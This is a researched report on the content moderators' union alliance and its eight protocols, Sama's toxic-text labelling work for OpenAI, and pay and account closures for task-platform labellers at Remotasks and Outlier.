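# The Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators and the workers who label data for AI

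## The alliance, its demands and its claim to include data labellers

The Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators is an international group of trade unions that organise people who review harmful posts for social media companies. It launched in Nairobi, Kenya, on 30 April 2025 with the support of UNI Global Union, a Swiss-based global federation of service-sector unions. Since June 2025 the alliance has asked TikTok, Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to adopt eight sets of working conditions, which it calls protocols. The inclusion of OpenAI raises the question of whether the alliance also speaks for people who prepare data for AI systems.

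### The work

A content moderator reviews material users have posted and decides whether it breaks a platform's rules. A data labeller, or annotator, tags text, images or video so that an AI system can learn from them. A labeller might draw a box round every pedestrian in a street scene or mark paragraphs as hateful or harmless. Some labellers compare or score a chatbot's answers, and the developer then trains the model to give the kind of answers the labellers prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

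The companies that need this work (client firms) usually buy it from outsourcing contractors such as Sama, Telus Digital or Teleperformance, which employ the workers. Other labellers find work through task platforms, websites that offer individual tasks and treat the people who do them as self-employed. *Engineered precarities* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, places "data workers" and "content moderators" in the same transnational supply chains but keeps the two terms distinct.

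The jobs overlap because a moderation decision is also a label. When a moderator removes a video as graphic violence, the platform gains a labelled example. With enough examples, it can train a toxic-content classifier, a model that detects violent, sexual or hateful material. Golden writes in *Irish tech workers at Meta and Covalen can turn to unions* that moderators at Covalen, a contractor for Meta in Dublin, "actively trained Meta AI tools". But plenty of labelling has nothing to do with moderation. For example, someone who draws boxes around pedestrians in images doesn't apply a platform's rules and may never see anything upsetting.

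### From a vote in Nairobi to an alliance of unions

Moderators in Kenya had tried to organise well before 2025. Sama fired Daniel Motaung, a Facebook moderator, in 2019 after he tried to form a union there. He called it the Alliance, which has since caused some confusion. On 1 May 2023 more than 150 current and former workers met in a Nairobi hotel and voted to register an African Content Moderators Union. TIME reported that they had worked for contractors serving Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI, and some earned as little as $1.50 an hour.

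People who had worked on ChatGPT attended and said they would join. One of them, Richard Mathenge, had worked on Sama's contract with OpenAI, which ended in 2022. He complained that workers like him had been "treated as different and less than moderators". TIME nonetheless called him a former ChatGPT content moderator, and Foxglove's *Looking back at the Nairobi content moderation summit* likewise counted ChatGPT among the services whose "social media content moderators" attended. As this report uses the term, preparing examples to make a chatbot less toxic is labelling. So the Kenyan movement included AI workers from the start, mostly by using the word "moderator" broadly enough to cover them.

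UNI does not appear in either account of that meeting. Foxglove, a legal non-profit, and Superrr Lab, a German one, paid for it. The 2025 alliance has a different structure because UNI is a global union federation, whose members are national trade unions. A moderator in Warsaw or Manila joins a union in their own country, and that union affiliates with UNI. UNI has affiliates in 150 countries and can negotiate company-wide agreements with multinationals, as it did with Teleperformance in 2022.

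Moderators belong to the alliance in the same indirect way. According to a report in The Verge, quoted in the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators*, the founding unions came from Ghana, Kenya, Turkey, Poland, Colombia, Portugal, Morocco, Tunisia and the Philippines, and unions from Ireland and Germany were expected to follow. The Kenyan union that UNI presented at the launch was the Communication Workers Union of Kenya, an established general union for the sector. UNI did not mention the African Content Moderators Union, though some people are active in both circles. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Kypraiou and colleagues, 2025) lists Sonia Kgomo, a former Facebook moderator, as an author under the African Content Moderators Union, and she also organises for a UNI-backed group discussed below.

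According to UNI Global Union's *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance* (2025), the founders set up the alliance to coordinate campaigns, research occupational health and safety, and provide "a global platform to bargain with tech companies ...". A Telus worker in Turkey, using the pseudonym Özlem, gave the reason for bargaining with the tech companies as well. She said that when moderators complain, managers reply that the client, TikTok, requires these conditions. If that is true, a union that bargains only with Telus is asking for changes that Telus cannot make.

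### What UNI's survey found

The alliance made its first demands on 18 June 2025, the day UNI Global Union published the research behind them, *The People Behind the Screens*. Researchers surveyed 206 moderators worldwide and interviewed more than forty workers in six countries. In the survey, 80.7% said their employer needed to do more to support their mental health, and over 70% said they moderate sexually explicit or violent content.

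The interviews are more informative than the percentages because they describe how the harm happens. Many moderators told UNI that up to half of their pay came from productivity bonuses, so they lost money if they slowed down. One in Tunisia said that daily video targets had more than doubled in a year and that people watched at double or triple speed to keep up. Some platforms offer a tool that blurs disturbing images, but moderators said they could not label precisely through the blur, so their scores fell and they switched it off. Two described a setting that let them opt out of the worst material. Using it often left them with few or no tasks, and the employer then counted them as inactive and did not pay them. Some companies had moderators rewatch the same disturbing clip until they classified it correctly.

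As evidence that these practices exist, this is good. Forty-odd interviews in six countries are enough to establish that a blurring tool can be available and still go unused, and why. As evidence of how common the practices are, it is weak. UNI gives no account of how it found the 206 respondents, how many people it approached, or how the answers divide by country and employer. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, but nothing suggests that the sample was random. Moderators whom a union can reach may be more dissatisfied than the rest. Equally, non-disclosure agreements and fear of dismissal may have kept some of the worst-treated away. (No whole number of people out of 206 comes to 80.7%, so presumably a few left that question blank.)

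The 81% figure also does not measure illness, since someone in good health can think that an employer should do more. UNI had no comparison group, such as ordinary call-centre staff, many of whom might agree with the same statement. For the link with post-traumatic stress and depression, UNI relies on moderators' own accounts and other people's research. It also reports that complaints about mental health fell by half among respondents who felt adequately trained. Training may have caused the drop, or employers who train people properly may also treat them better in other ways.

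Telus Digital's internal estimates put distressing material at under 5% of all content reviewed, the company told the Thomson Reuters Foundation in Interaksyon's *Content moderators for Big Tech unite to tackle mental trauma* (2025). This is compatible with UNI's figure, because UNI counted workers who see any such material, while Telus counted items. If a moderator reviews a thousand videos in a shift and 5% are distressing, that moderator still sees fifty distressing videos.

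### The eight protocols

The protocols are the conditions that the alliance wants client firms to impose throughout their supply chains. Unions from the nine founding countries helped to shape them and ratified them in Nairobi. "Egregious content" is the alliance's term for the most disturbing material, such as killings, torture and child abuse.

| Protocol | What the alliance asks for |
|---|---|
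| 1. Exposure limits | At most one hour of egregious content a day and five hours a week, with rotation to milder work; blurring, greyscale or excerpts; a change of queue on request, without penalty |
| 2. Productivity | No quotas for egregious content; human-led evaluation of performance; a right to challenge algorithmic decisions on pay, promotion and dismissal; no penalty for toilet breaks |
| 3. Training | Paid training before any sensitive material, repeated every year; training for managers within two weeks of starting; no use of non-disclosure agreements to stop talk about health, safety or working conditions |
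| 4. Support | Round-the-clock assistance; individual counselling sessions of at least 45 minutes each month; monthly peer groups; therapists independent of the employer; access for at least 24 months after the contract ends |
| 5. Jobs and pay | Permanent full-time posts with sick pay and health insurance; a living wage |
| 6. Safety committees | Joint committees with worker representatives whom the workers elect; regular audits |
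| 7. Migrant workers | Contracts in the worker's own language; legal help with visas at the employer's cost; residence permits and housing that do not depend on the employer alone |
| 8. Union rights | No interference with organising; access for the union; collective bargaining |

The first protocol has the most specific numbers and the least evidence for them. UNI justifies the cap by comparison with emergency services, but its examples, which include debriefing within 24 to 72 hours of an incident and rotation out of homicide or child abuse units, are not hourly limits. UNI cites no study to support one hour rather than two. It also doesn't specify who decides which posts count as egregious, which could matter a good deal to a contractor with targets to meet.

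If distressing items take about as long to review as others, Telus's 5% would fill half an hour of a ten-hour shift, and the average moderator would already be within the cap. The cap would protect those who get far more distressing material than average. UNI heard of one team leader who gave all the sexually explicit material to a single worker because that worker was the best at reviewing it. A moderator in Colombia described a dedicated queue for inappropriate contact with children. In jobs like these, a daily cap would force the employer to spread the work over more people, which costs money.

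Telus told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that it already complies with the demands, and Meta said it audits its contractors to check that they provide the on-site support it requires. Both claims are hard to verify without outside inspection, which is the purpose of the sixth protocol. Some of the other demands are easier to check, because a contract or payslip can show whether the job is permanent, how much of the pay is bonus, and whether counselling continues for two years after the job ends. The demand for a living wage is harder to check because UNI sets neither an amount nor a method for calculating one.

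### Whether the alliance covers AI labellers

The strongest textual evidence that the alliance includes data labellers is that it names OpenAI. In UNI Global Union's statement of 18 June 2025, *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain*, the alliance calls on OpenAI to adopt the protocols. UNI adds that OpenAI, like TikTok, Meta and Alphabet, controls the training procedures, tools and performance measures of contracted moderators. But UNI's research published that day lists the biggest buyers of moderation as Alphabet, Amazon, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft and X, and does not mention OpenAI. The launch statement in April did not mention it either. UNI did not explain which of OpenAI's workers it meant.

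UNI also argues that moderators train AI. It states this as fact in the summary of its research and in the June statement, but its interviews provide weaker evidence. Moderators believed that their labels were used to train automated filters, and UNI met nobody whose employer had told them what the labels were for. The belief is plausible, given how classifiers work. If it is correct, moderators do some labelling, and AI companies may owe them something for it. But that would not make a person who scores chatbot answers a moderator, or mean that a union of moderators represents her.

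UNI's own organising goes further than the alliance's texts. The UNI-backed group African Tech Workers Rising was active before the alliance existed. In February 2025 Kgomo went to the AI Action Summit in Paris on the group's behalf to speak for "content moderators, data labellers, AI trainers and others", according to UNI Global Union's *We’re the unseen force behind AI*. The group's stated goal, in UNI Global Union's *African Tech Workers Rising*, is a binding agreement for the whole sector that commits technology companies to living wages, safe jobs and the right to organise. To achieve this, it plans to identify and train leaders among moderators and "data enrichment workers" (another name for labellers) in Nairobi, who will then build an online network across the continent, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Africa Tech Workers Rising, Kenya* (2025).

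UNI Global Union also has a page called *Tech Workers Rising*, without "African" in the title. Its opening "we" includes moderators, labellers and "other data supply chain workers", and the eight protocols are printed underneath. A labeller could fairly read that as an offer to include her. But UNI has not rewritten the protocols for labellers. The heading is still "sustainable content moderation", and the first item still limits time spent "moderating harmful content".

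Ben Richards of UNI came closest to explaining how the alliance relates to data labellers, at a United Nations webinar that Kleshcheva reported in March 2026 in *How AI is already reshaping working conditions*. He said that workers in the data supply chain fall into "two main groups", moderators and labellers, and that both describe extreme pressure, constant monitoring, low wages and damage to their mental health. He then described what UNI was building as a global alliance of content moderators. On this evidence, UNI rather than the alliance claims to speak for labellers. The alliance is named for moderators, based its demands on a survey of moderators, and wrote protocols for moderators. As of December 2026, it seems to have published no later text that names labellers as members, and there seem to be no reports of a new union joining on their behalf.

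The protocols on collective bargaining, limits on non-disclosure agreements and the right to challenge an algorithm's decision on pay would suit data labellers with hardly a change of wording. The exposure cap and the counselling would matter to those who label violent or sexual text and images, but very little to those who label traffic. The protocols would be hardest to apply to task platforms, because permanent contracts, elected safety committees and two years of support after the contract ends all require an employer, and a platform that treats its workers as self-employed denies being one.

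At the end of 2023, ten Kenyan labellers formed a collective that they wanted to turn into a trade union. This proved difficult in Kenya, so in early 2025 they founded the Data Labelers Association instead. According to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, it had 800 members within a few months, most of whom keep their membership secret for fear of the platforms. In June 2026 the association joined a coalition of seven African labour organisations that lobbied the International Labour Conference in Geneva for a binding convention on platform work. HapaKenya's coverage of the campaign does not list UNI or the alliance among the participants. The coalition's demands go beyond the protocols, calling on platforms to recognise workers as employees, pay for all hours worked, stop charging sign-up fees and stop closing accounts without good reason.

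The distinction matters less where a contractor employs both kinds of worker on one site. Covalen's staff in Dublin belong to the Communications Workers' Union (CWU), which UNI Europa's *Global agreement in action* identifies as UNI's Irish affiliate. Covalen announced 420 job losses in November 2025, and many of the people affected did annotation work, according to The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (2026). They went on strike in January 2026, and UNI's general secretary, Christy Hoffman, publicly backed them. A UNI union therefore represented people who label data in a dispute, but it did so through its own section for technology workers. CWU's *Covalen workers to strike in Dublin over union recognition* (2026) mentions neither the alliance nor the protocols, and Ireland was not among the alliance's nine founding countries.

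In the United States, a UNI affiliate has also taken up data labellers' conditions directly, outside the alliance. The Communications Workers of America's Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity published *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which covers American data workers' low pay, unpaid training time and lack of mental health protections.

Moderators' unions have a practical reason to want labellers as members, because the potential membership of an alliance confined to moderators may shrink. That reason has grown stronger since the protocols appeared. In March 2026 Meta announced plans to use advanced AI systems that would reduce its reliance on outside suppliers for moderation, and the following month Covalen, which sells Meta both moderation and AI training, gave notice of about 720 further possible redundancies, according to RTÉ's *Strike action at outsourcing firm Covalen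 begins*. In November, Elton (2026) reported in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok is cutting moderators too. None of this shows that platforms can do without people altogether, and UNI wrote in 2025 that human moderators "remain essential – and will continue to be". But the alliance's protocols contain nothing on redundancy pay, one of the main issues in Dublin.

Data Workers United offers labellers an alternative to the Alliance, and is perhaps a rival to it. The network expressly covers people who label data, moderate content and give feedback on AI models. Its first online meeting, in late November 2026, drew more than a hundred people. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, names its backers as the Distributed AI Research Institute, a research collective, and Superrr, the German group that helped to pay for the Nairobi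 meeting in 2023. UNI is not among them. The network is not a trade union and cannot bargain for workers. It plans to offer training, contacts and help with labour disputes over two years, and is considering a world congress for the autumn of 2027.

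## Labelling toxic text: Sama's contracts with OpenAI

Between November 2021 and March 2022, Sama employees in Nairobi labelled text for OpenAI, including passages about sexual abuse, violence and hatred. OpenAI used the labels to train a toxic-content classifier. The workers read much the same kind of material as content moderators, though they did not remove posts.

### From a labelled passage to a filter

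OpenAI trained GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, on hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet, including its most toxic text. No team of people could have checked it all, but people can label a sample, and a developer can then train a second, smaller system to imitate their judgement on the rest. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) explains how OpenAI does this.

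Labellers classify passages using OpenAI's written definitions. These cover five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), some of which are graded by severity, so that sexual content involving children ranks above ordinary erotica. When labellers disagree with OpenAI's own auditors, they discuss the case together and OpenAI tightens the instructions. In March 2022, a Sama labeller read an erotic story that opens with a rape and then becomes ambiguous about consent. She asked OpenAI whether it counted as sexual violence, but the documents that TIME saw contain no answer.

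In training, the classifier scores each passage from 0 to 1 for every category, estimating the probability that the passage belongs to that category. The training program compares the scores with the human labels and adjusts the classifier to reduce the difference. With enough examples, the classifier can score text that nobody has labelled.

Those examples are hard to find. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled mentioned self-harm. So OpenAI uses the current version of the classifier to help choose what people label next. It picks some passages at random, some that the classifier scores as probably toxic, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. Markov and colleagues found that, in the rarest categories, this yielded up to 22 times as many undesired examples as random sampling. This saves labelling time, but it also deliberately gives labellers more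 disturbing text to read. OpenAI also had GPT-3 write artificial examples for rare categories, but people still had to read and label many of them.

A developer can use the finished classifier to check a chatbot's replies before users see them and withhold any that score above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more abuse but also blocks some harmless fiction and medical advice. The developer can also run the classifier over scraped text and discard the worst passages before training the next model. OpenAI confirmed to TIME that Sama's work contributed to both uses.

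None of this was RLHF. Sama's labellers did not rate a chatbot's answers, and their labels trained a separate detector rather than the chatbot itself. (OpenAI published its paper five months after Sama delivered its last batch, so some details of the Nairobi project may have differed.)

### TIME's investigation and the companies' replies

Most public knowledge of the project comes from a TIME investigation published in January 2023. The investigation drew on hundreds of pages of internal Sama and OpenAI documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four Sama employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Most were junior labellers, called "agents", who earned a basic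 salary of about $170 a month plus a bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit.

Sama and OpenAI disputed several points.

| Point | What TIME reported | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250, according to three workers | Sama: 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $1.44 for agents; up to $2 for the quality analysts who checked their work | Sama: $1.46 to $3.74 after tax; it would not say which jobs paid the most |
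| OpenAI's fee of $12.50 an hour | Six to nine times what workers took home | Sama: the fee also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, according to all four workers; two said they could only attend group sessions, and one that Sama repeatedly refused individual ones | Sama: individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |
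| Pressure to produce | Demands for productivity made counselling sessions rare | OpenAI: it set no productivity targets, and Sama managed pay and mental health provision |
| Value of the contracts | About $200,000 as signed | OpenAI: about $150,000 in the end, because the work stopped early |

Sama and the workers disagree most about the workload. A labeller has just over two minutes for each passage at 250 a shift, and nearly eight at 70. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, so two minutes would be very tight for the longer ones. The contract value allows a rough check. At $12.50 an hour, $150,000 would cover 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 nine-hour shifts. That is enough for some 93,000 passages at Sama's rate and 200,000 or more at the workers' rate. TIME wrote that OpenAI sent "tens of thousands" of snippets, which fits Sama's figure better. The comparison is inconclusive,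 though, because quality analysts reread passages that agents had already labelled, and the billed hours may not match the hours worked.

Sama's and the workers' accounts of counselling could both be true, because Sama described what employees were entitled to and the workers described what they could get while meeting their targets. In UNI's interviews, moderators also described protections that they could not realistically use.

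OpenAI also said in 2023 that it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that their exposure to explicit content "would have a limit". It did not give a number, and TIME did not report any such limit in the contracts.

The work ended eight months early, and Sama and its employees gave different reasons. In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot, collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50, about 56 cents each. According to a billing document, some carried OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began, and that Sama then cancelled the pilot and all its other OpenAI projects. OpenAI called the request a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted such images and had not opened the files, so it could not confirm what they contained. But all four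 employees said managers had told them the work was ending because of TIME's 14 February story about Sama's Facebook moderators. Three days after that story, Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. The timing is consistent with both explanations, and they may both be true.

### What a one-hour cap would have meant

The alliance's first protocol would limit each person to one hour of egregious content a day. If Sama's three dozen labellers were exactly 36 people, each labelling for a full nine-hour shift, they would supply 324 hours of labelling a day. If all the text counted as egregious, the cap would reduce that to 36 hours, and Sama would have needed 324 people, nine times the staff, to label as much as before.

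That is the extreme case, because a classifier also needs harmless examples to learn the difference. If a third of the labelling time went on egregious text, Sama would have needed 108 people, and if a ninth or less did, the cap would have changed nothing. The cap's effect therefore depends heavily on what counts as egregious. The blurring and greyscale that the protocol calls for would not help people who label text, because they have to read it.

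Employing nine times as many people would not necessarily cost nine times as much, because each person would have eight hours a day left for other work. Sama had plenty of milder work, such as tagging images, and if it could fill those hours, the main extra cost would be recruiting, training and counselling another 288 people. If Sama could not fill them but still paid everyone full-time, as the alliance wants, an hour of labelling would cost up to $112.50 instead of $12.50, and the $200,000 contracts would come to $1.8 million. OpenAI could have paid that, since it was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion when TIME published its story. A contractor on a fixed hourly fee probably could not, which is a good reason to address the demand to the client firm.

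The cap would spread the same 324 hours of exposure over 324 people instead of 36. This would reduce the total harm if the ninth hour of a shift does more damage than the first. If every hour does the same damage, the total harm would stay the same but be shared among more people, and a larger group will include more people with a history of trauma.

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. Those who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point scale of psychological distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly, who scored almost the same as people who saw it less often. These results suggest it might be better to keep some days entirely free of such material, which the protocol does not require, since one hour a day, five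 days a week, is still daily exposure. But the survey asked how often people saw distressing content, not for how many hours, and a single survey cannot show that the exposure came before the distress. *Behind the screen*, from the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), lists limiting exposure among the useful protections, alongside adequate breaks and better organisation of work.

### The evidence of harm

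All four workers who spoke to TIME said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic description of bestiality committed in front of a child. Their accounts show that text alone can disturb people badly, but not how many of the three dozen workers it disturbed, since those who suffered most may have been the most willing to talk.

Larger studies exist, but they mostly concern moderators. Equidem, a labour rights group, interviewed 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), and reported post-traumatic stress, substance dependency and punishment for speaking out. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites 60 incidents of psychological harm that Equidem recorded among 76 workers. This is not a rate of illness, because one person can report several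 incidents. OpenAI responded that it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third party cos for multinational tech firms*. In IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, an Equidem researcher describing the interviews singled out repeated exposure to extremely violent video, which Sama's text labellers did not watch.

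The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, surveyed data workers in India and Kenya. Rani and Williams's *The human cogs in the AI machine* attributes these workers' reduced well-being to unequal power and a lack of transparency in how the work is organised. The paper covers working conditions across several kinds of AI, from chatbots to driverless cars, so it contains little about how toxic text in particular affects people.

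The diagnoses of former Facebook moderators in Kenya are stronger evidence in one respect, because a psychiatrist made them. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed the moderators for a lawsuit against Meta and Sama, as Stockwell (2024) reported in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*. Of the 185 people in the case, 144 volunteered for assessment, and 81% of those had severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), according to le Grange (2024) in *Kenya*. In an affidavit quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, Kanyanya stated that many were still in a precarious emotional state about a year after leaving the job. The 81% figure is not an estimate for moderators in general, because everyone assessed was suing and had volunteered, and the material included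 videos of murder and child abuse.

For *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed a wider group than the claimants, made up of 134 current and former moderators across Africa, mostly from Meta and TikTok contracts. On the distress scale that Spence and DeMarco had used, the African moderators averaged 21.9 points, against 10.7 in the earlier study. Differences in who answered may explain part of that gap. Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited through moderators' online groups, and 62% of their respondents had left the work, whereas Spence and DeMarco reached four-fifths of the moderators at a single firm. Neither study had a control group of people in other jobs.

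The African survey is more useful for comparing the moderators in its own sample. Distress scores were about 0.9 points higher for each step up a seven-level scale of how often moderators were exposed, or 5.4 points from bottom to top. Former moderators who had found other work scored 4.1 points lower than those who had not. Losing the job may therefore cause nearly as much distress as the content, though distress can also make it harder to find work. In interviews, moderators blamed expired work permits, poor pay and confidentiality agreements as well as what they had watched.

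By contrast, an industry study found little change in moderators' secondary traumatic stress, which comes from witnessing other people's suffering. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators in a resilience programme at TaskUs, the contractor that employs the researchers. On a scale from 10 to 50, their average stress score was 21.1 in the first three months and 21.2 after roughly a year. Burnout rose slightly. But only 131 of the 311 were still in the sample at the last measurement, and the researchers could not tell how many of the others had left the company. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological risk, and the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the programme helped. It does suggest that severe trauma within the first year is not inevitable for moderators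 who are screened and get paid time for support.

None of this research appears to separate text from video. Participants in the TaskUs study handled both, as did many in the other studies. Text may be easier to bear because it has no sound or images, or harder because workers have to read long passages closely and picture what they describe. The direct evidence on the kind of work Sama did for OpenAI is still mostly the four interviews.

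### What the jobs were worth

The case for Sama rests on a randomised trial, which is unusually good evidence. In *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) randomly divided 1,115 applicants to Sama's free training course into three groups. One received nothing, one received the training, and one received the training and a referral for a job at Sama. After an average of two and a half years, the group with referrals earned 37% more than the control group and had an unemployment rate about 10 percentage points lower. The difference in earnings was 60% for women and 26% for men. Training without a referral brought no clear benefit, so the gains came from the job.

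Only about half of those referred ever worked at Sama, so the gain for people who got a job was presumably larger than 37%. People who had since left Sama also earned more than the control group. Referrals were assigned at random, so the difference is unlikely to reflect more capable people choosing Sama. Life satisfaction also rose. However, the trial finished before the OpenAI contracts began, so the people in the sample were not hired to read toxic text for OpenAI. Atkin and colleagues describe the work as tagging and annotating images, classifying data and building datasets.

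Sama's entry-level jobs paid well compared with Kenya's lowest legal wage, and about the same as the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi. Atkin and colleagues put average pay at $301 a month including benefits, about two and a half times Kenya's formal minimum wage. TIME compared take-home pay of $1.32 an hour with the receptionist's minimum of $1.52. Spread over 22 nine-hour shifts, $301 is also $1.52 an hour. The comparisons differ because Atkin and colleagues used a lower minimum wage and counted benefits, while TIME compared pay after tax with a legal minimum that presumably applies before tax.

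In a survey cited in *What if decent work was universal?*, published by the German development ministry's BMZ Digital.Global, 93% of Kenyan workers at outsourcing firms said such work was their main source of income, though earnings were very low. Rani, Gobel and Dhir (2024) note that some of these firms aim to employ young graduates and people from disadvantaged groups. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford project that rates working conditions, contrasts the promise of digital jobs in Kenya with workers' allegations of mental harm and unfair dismissal.

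Not all of Sama's labellers welcomed the end of the OpenAI work. One recalled that when managers told them in February 2022 that Sama no longer wanted to expose them to such content, they replied that "it was a way to provide for our families". Most moved to projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. Over 22 nine-hour shifts, the bonus had come to about 35 cents of the $12.50 that OpenAI paid per hour.

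## Paid by the task: Scale AI, Remotasks and the rating of AI answers

People who label data through a task platform usually have no salary, shift or office, all of which Sama's labellers had. One of the best-known platforms, Remotasks, belongs to Scale AI, a San Francisco company that sells labelled data to AI developers. Scale also owns Outlier, which recruits people to write prompts for chatbots and rate the answers. It calls these workers "contributors" and treats them as self-employed.

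### From sign-up to payday

A new worker registers on the platform's website and proves her identity. She then completes training and tests, often unpaid, which decide which projects she can join. Tasks for those projects appear in a queue shared with other workers, and she has to claim one before they run out. A reviewer or a program then accepts or rejects the work she submits. The Remotasks website told users "You're paid per accepted task", with payment through PayPal on Thursdays, according to Nairobi News. The platform can also close her account, which ends her access to work and sometimes to money she believes she has earned.

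A woman whom Fairwork (2025) calls Alejandra went through most of this at Appen, another supplier of labelled data. She worked six to nine hours a day, including unpaid training and qualification tests. She got alerts about tasks that were gone by the time she reached her computer. She aimed to earn $10 to $15 a day, but on some days she made $1 or $3. In September 2024, the morning after she earned her daily maximum of $30, she found she had lost her account, and four months later she still didn't know why.

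An invented example shows how the unpaid parts add up. Suppose a platform pays $0.50 for a task that takes five minutes, or $6 an hour. In her first week, a labeller spends 40 hours at her computer: 6 on unpaid tests, 10 waiting for tasks and 24 labelling. She submits 288 tasks, the platform rejects 36, and she earns $126. That is $3.15 an hour. In general:

real hourly wage = advertised hourly wage × share of time spent on tasks × share of tasks accepted

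Here, $6 × 0.6 × 0.875 = $3.15. A platform can therefore cut workers' earnings without changing the price of a task, for example by admitting so many people that the task queue is often empty.

Fairwork surveyed 776 platform workers in 100 countries. Of these, 31.2% had experienced non-payment, 38% had experienced late payment, and 40% did not know of any appeals process. Fairwork did not aim for a representative sample, and its respondents included translators and other freelancers, so these are not rates for data labellers.

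### What a rater sees

For RLHF, a rater typically sees a user's prompt, two or more answers from a chatbot, and instructions on how to judge them. She picks the better answer, or scores each one for qualities such as accuracy and safety, and may have to explain her choice. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, developers usually assume that a rater will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). If A scores one point higher than B, this probability is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

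OpenAI used this method in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork, and they ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives the developer 36 pairs to learn from. Two contractors agreed on the better answer only about 73% of the time, so a platform that rejects ratings for differing from the majority's will refuse to pay for some careful work.

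Some raters have to try to get harmful answers from a chatbot. They might write a prompt meant to make it explain how to hurt someone, then read the answer and mark whether it is safe. The developer can then train the model to refuse such requests. Like Sama's labellers, these raters read disturbing text, but they also have to write some of it.

People no longer supply all the feedback. Developers can have another AI model check answers against written rules, and a program can often check answers in mathematics or code. Human raters are still useful where judging an answer takes expertise, and platforms such as Outlier and Mercor also recruit specialists, including doctors, lawyers and programmers. Outsiders can't easily estimate how much of the feedback now comes from AI. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta would not even disclose which human annotation services they used, Silva reports in *Big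 Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, published by the research group SOMO.

### Remotasks in Kenya and the Philippines

Some Kenyan labellers did not know that Scale AI owned Remotasks, according to an investigation that Brookings cites. That made it harder for them to take a complaint to Scale, let alone to the AI companies that bought their work.

Their main complaint was about pay. Ephantus Kanyugi told CBS News that Remotasks would close an account the day before payday and say that the worker had violated a policy. The company replied that it had paid for all work done "in line with our community guidelines". Both statements could be true, because Remotasks decided who had broken the guidelines. Workers said they had no way to complain.

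In March 2024 Remotasks told its Kenyan users by email that it would stop operating there on 8 March. It gave no specific reason but promised to pay for completed work, according to Wanga (2024), in *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations*. It also cut off workers in Nigeria and Pakistan that month, according to Gold's summary of Rest of World's reporting. CBS News noted that the Kenyan closure came as workers were starting to complain publicly. The complaints may have contributed, but they do not obviously explain why Remotasks also left the other two countries.

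*Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024) reports that the closures affected thousands of accounts in Africa. Okinyi had worked for Remotasks himself and, before that, as a moderator and a labeller at Sama. There is also a black market in accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a WhatsApp group, run from a Kenyan phone number, that offered verified Outlier accounts based in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Anyone who labels through a bought account is in a weak position to dispute their pay, because they would have to reveal that the account belongs to someone else.

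In the Philippines, people who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division said they earned less than the legal minimum wage and had no health insurance or paid leave, according to a 2025 Equal Times investigation that Silva cites. Scale told SOMO that Remotasks contributors are independent contractors who "choose when and how much they work", and that it has guardrails to keep their earnings at or above local minimum wages. The disagreement may partly be about which hours count. With a minimum wage of $4 an hour, the labeller in the invented example would earn more than the minimum if only her time on tasks counted ($5.25 an hour, after rejections), but less if all her hours that week counted.

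### What Fairwork's score measures

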